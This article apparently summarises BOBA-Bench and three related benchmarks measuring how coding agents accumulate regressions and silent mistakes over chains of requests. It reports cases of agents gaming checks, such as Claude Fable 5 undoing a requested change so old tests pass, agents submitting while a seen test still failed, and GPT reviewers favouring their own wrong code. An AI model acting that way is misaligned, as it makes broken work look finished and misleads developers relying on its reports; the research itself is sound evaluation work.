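| Model | All hidden tests pass at the end | Also no miss or regression on the way | A passing test broke at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 35.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
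| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 42.4 |

On average, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed every hidden test, and just under 40% did so without a miss or regression along the way. On a sample of 58 chains, four models completed no more chains with the Codex, OpenHands or pi harnesses than with the original harness, and often completed fewer.

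### How small failure rates compound

Let *h* be the chance that a chain with no failures so far has its first one at the next request. If *h* stays constant, the share of chains with no failures after 20 requests is

(1 − *h*)²⁰

If *h* is 3%, 54% of chains stay clean through all 20 requests, and if it is 6%, only 29% do. The ten models' measured rates were close to this range. From those rates, the formula predicts that between 29% and 57% of chains stay clean, depending on the model, and the first attempts produced between 28% and 56%. For 90% of chains to stay clean, a model could fail no more than about once in 200 requests.

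For every model, the risk was at least as high in the last five requests of a chain as in the first five.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast these results with requests taken one at a time, about 95% of which succeed. This contrast doesn't prove that mistakes spread, because 20 unrelated requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. They also compared the same request on sound and faulty code, which is the comparison needed to prove it.

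Agents rarely repaired old mistakes by themselves. Of the tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, 27% later passed again, usually within one or two requests. By the end, 360 of the 1,697 chains that broke had recovered fully.

The models also tended to fail on the same chains and requests. All ten failed 44 of the 280 chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed 46 others. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would have fallen into each group. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failure came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. Switching to another model may therefore help little with the hardest requests, some of which may have unclear instructions or faulty tests.

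### New features that break old ones

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a regression. Most of these regressions broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only older behaviour broke.

One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function, here to turn it into a command. GPT-5.6 made each one work alone, as the request required. Request 9 asked for a way to combine all three on one function. In a new conversation, the model looked through the project's history, saw that the decorators were new, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote two of them, and they no longer worked alone. The tests it ran on this part of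 the project passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

An outdated test can cause the same kind of damage. Request 2 for lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, was to remove the colon after names in its output, and Claude Fable 5 did so. Two old tests still expected the colon, because the developers' updated versions were among the hidden tests. At request 4, the agent ran the whole suite, saw those two tests fail, and put the colon back to make them pass. Developers would normally update old tests along with the code, but an agent can make this mistake in any project where somebody forgets to.

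### Agent-written code and unchecked code

An agent might struggle with later requests because agents write code that is hard to extend, or because the code contains mistakes nobody has found. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

To test the first, they gave models the same request on two versions of a project, both of which had passed all the hidden tests so far. Developers had written the earlier changes in one version, and the agent had written them in the other, retrying each request until it passed. Across eleven models, the agents succeeded on average one percentage point less often on their own code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. Agent code that has passed good tests is therefore nearly as good a base as human code. But the comparison may make agent code look better than it is, because it leaves out between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model,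 where the agent never produced a passing version to build on.

To test the second explanation, the researchers let agents continue after a silent miss and counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so that the old fault didn't count twice. Across five models, the failure rate was on average 18 percentage points higher after a silent miss than after a request that had passed.

Part of that increase occurs because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. To correct for this, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' code. The table shows the percentage that failed.

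| Model | After a request that passed | After a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, on the developers' code | Difference between the last two (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

With the correction applied, an undetected mistake raised the next request's failure rate by 9 to 19 percentage points. The effect is clear for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, but for Claude Fable 5 it could be due to chance. It remained even when the next request didn't involve changing the code from the missed request, so direct reuse of the faulty code may not fully explain it.

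Failures became more common as undetected mistakes built up. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests when no earlier request was still failing and on 78.1% when three or more were. This comparison is weaker evidence because chains with several requests still failing are also further along and often harder.

### Why the agents' own tests gave little warning

The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. A passing run therefore provided almost no information about whether the work was right.

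Running tests could still have helped earlier, if it led agents to fix mistakes before they submitted, but there were too few submissions without tests to measure that. Once an agent was ready to submit, its passing tests were a poor reason to trust the result, and 59% of the misses followed a passing run.

Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 failed attempts from earlier runs. In at least 43 of them, the agent had seen the problem. Its output had mentioned a test that later failed in grading, and the test was still failing the last time it appeared.

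The developers' tests were much more useful. In another version of the comparison between agent and human code, Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project, where the agent could read and run them. For the two models with reliable data, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, success on the next request rose by four to five percentage points. Their success rates had been about 93 to 95%, so this removed more than half of their failures.

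Those tests can show an agent that it is breaking earlier work, which GPT-5.6 did in cleo. They also show which names and conventions later requests will rely on, so some of the gain may come from reading the tests rather than running them. Well-maintained projects keep tests for earlier features, so the main BOBA-Bench results are most relevant to projects where agents add features and nobody adds reliable tests for them.

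### Asking another model to review the work

A team without good tests might ask a second agent to review each change. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 1,090 pairs of implementations. Both implementations in a pair came from the same model and the same request, but only one had passed the hidden tests. Ten models reviewed every implementation without being told which model had written it, and they could write and run their own tests. The table shows results for five of the reviewers.

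| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted (%) | Correct code rejected (%) | Pairs with both verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Across all ten reviewers, the verdict was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted nearly everything. The stricter ones caught more faults but also rejected a large share of the correct code.

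In practice, even the best reviewer would mostly reject correct submissions, because most submissions are correct. Suppose 86 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, which was the error rate of the agents' submissions. A reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5's error rates would catch about 20 of them and reject about 71 correct ones, so fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be justified.

The three GPT models also accepted far more of their own wrong implementations (68 to 82%) than of those by other models (37 to 52%), although nothing identified the author. A reviewer from a different developer might therefore find more faults, but a stricter reviewer doesn't help if it also rejects correct work.

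This was a hard test because every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it, so the obvious mistakes were gone. In some cases, the hidden test may also have been wrong and the code right, which no reviewer could have known.

### What one outside message does to a whole chain

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how telling the agent only that verification had failed affects a whole chain of requests. Whenever a hidden test failed after one of the first 19 requests, the agent received that request again in a new conversation, along with the failure message, and had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

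On average, the share of chains that passed every hidden test at the end rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for seven of the ten models it was too large to attribute to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test later failed, from about 35% to 41%.

Keeping the conversation from one request to the next may help a good deal. In earlier runs, each chain was one long conversation, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 20 requests in 52% of chains without help. When each request began a new conversation, only 36% of its first attempts passed every request with no regression. The two sets of runs differed in other ways, so this gap doesn't measure precisely how much remembering earlier work helps. In the single-conversation runs, sending the model a message after each failure raised the completion rate from 52%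 to 68%.

Occasional false alarms removed little of the benefit, but frequent ones removed most of it. The false-alarm experiment covered 100 chains, each in one long conversation. GPT-5.6 completed 44% of the chains with no messages and 60% with accurate ones. It completed 58% when one in ten correct submissions also drew a false alarm, and 47% when half of them did.

### Limits of BOBA-Bench

BOBA-Bench uses only Python, and half of its projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code at the start of their first chain. The requests in a chain also depend on each other less than the chain's length suggests. About 73% of requests after the first use something that an earlier one introduced, but the longest line of such dependencies in a typical chain has only six links. A large commercial system could have more dependencies for a mistake to spread through, but it might also have better tests.

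Language models wrote the instructions from the hidden tests and checked them against those tests. Human reviewers have not yet assessed a sample of the instructions. When two models tried each request on its own, starting from the developers' code, both failed every attempt at 20% of the requests. In the chains, agents passed these requests only slightly less often than the rest, so these requests don't explain the results.

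Faulty tests matter more. A model re-examined the doubtful failures and classified 795 of them as faults in the hidden test, which is 17% of all the failures in the first attempts. If the same share applied to first failures, a measured failure rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 4.2%. The share of chains without a failure would then rise from 36% to 43%, still under half.

Some models may also have seen the projects in training. Three Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, could reproduce 14 to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word. They did not do measurably better on the projects they had memorised, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out an advantage.

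### Other tests of accumulated changes

In three other benchmarks, agents also build on their own earlier work. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program and then extend it. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they add a series of features to an existing project. In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), they bring an old version of a project up to the standard of a later one, with test results after every round.

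| Benchmark | Size | What the agent builds on | Feedback between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench | 280 chains of 20 requests, Python | A human project plus its own changes | None, or one message after a failure |
| SlopCodeBench | 36 problems with 196 steps, tested in Python | Only its own code | None |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones in 7 projects, five languages | A human project plus its own changes | None from the hidden tests |
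| SWE-CI | 100 tasks from 68 projects, Python | A human project plus its own changes | Failing tests, turned into requirements |

The published version of SWE-CI has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

### Code that becomes harder to change

In one SlopCodeBench problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. The second specification adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the program, instead of keeping them separate, will have to rewrite much of it. The specifications leave such design choices to the agent.

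No model passed every step of any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier steps, on 14.8% of steps. Without the earlier tests, it passed 28.1% of steps. These results can't show how much of the difficulty came from the agents' earlier code, because no model tried to implement the later specifications starting from a sound program written by someone else.

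The code did become more tangled. Erosion, which Chapados and colleagues also measured, is the concentration of code in overly complicated functions. It increased in 77% of runs. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the model repeated nearly the same code for each new option.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in the human projects. It also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but this comparison is rough because a step in SlopCodeBench adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change only a few lines.

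Telling agents to avoid bloated code improved their programs from the start, but in most cases the code kept deteriorating at about the same rate. For the three GPT models tested, the share of steps that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents complexity reports on this benchmark, erosion almost disappeared, but the hidden-test results didn't detectably improve. So tangled code may not be the main reason agents fail here, though it could matter more over hundreds of changes.

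### New features and growing damage

SWE-Milestone is closer to the maintenance of a large project. A milestone is a group of related commits that together add one capability, and the developers' own solutions average 570 lines per milestone. The agent receives each milestone after finishing the ones that milestone depends on. Hidden tests then check both the new capability and everything that should still work.

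Deng and colleagues score each milestone on two quantities. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

precision = (*fixed* + 1) / (*fixed* + *broken* + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones. An agent that passed all 17 new tests and broke 17 old ones (less than 0.3%) would have a recall of 100%, a precision of only 51% and a score of 68%. The score is therefore very sensitive to regressions. This suits a project that people depend on, but it can make a mostly working program look worse than it is.

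Models scored over 80% when each milestone began from the developers' code. When they had to build on their own work, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of milestones. The drop was largest in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they didn't keep the old ones working. Deng and colleagues conclude that regressions limit progress more than an inability to write new code. This is consistent with the BOBA-Bench results and extends them to Go, Rust, Java and TypeScript, although with only seven projects. Cuadron and Gupta point out that the drop reflects both the difficulty of building on agent-written code and the damage from mistakes nobody caught. Their own comparison suggests that the uncaught mistakes have a much larger effect, at least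 in small Python projects.

### Whether tests in the loop slow the decline

SWE-CI gives agents the most information about their mistakes. Each task starts from an old version of a project and uses the tests from a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each round, the harness runs those tests, and an architect agent reads the failures and writes up to five requirements. A programmer agent then changes the code but may not run tests itself. The rounds continue until all the tests pass, up to a limit of 20.

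This feedback didn't prevent regressions. Most of the 20 models broke at least one passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in more than half. Most models also finished fewer than half of the tasks. The largest gains came in the first four rounds, and weaker models often used all 20 rounds without finishing the task.

The code showed little sign of getting steadily worse from round to round. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, not many more than the ten expected by chance. Chen and colleagues also note that the easy requirements come first, so agents spend later rounds on harder ones. Because the tests stay the same throughout a task, an agent can repair a regression in the next round. The agents in BOBA-Bench's main experiment had no prompt to do so.

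SWE-CI has no comparison group that worked without the test results, so it can't show how much worse the code would have been. The programmer also couldn't run tests during a round. It learned about regressions only after it had finished, which probably made them more common.

In SWE-Milestone, the agents that kept a project going longest explored the code before changing it and tested their changes in a disciplined way. Agents that skipped testing or kept trying changes without understanding the failures declined faster. This is weaker evidence than BOBA-Bench's experiments, because better models may simply have better habits. In those experiments, the same models did better when they were given the developers' earlier tests or a message after each failure.
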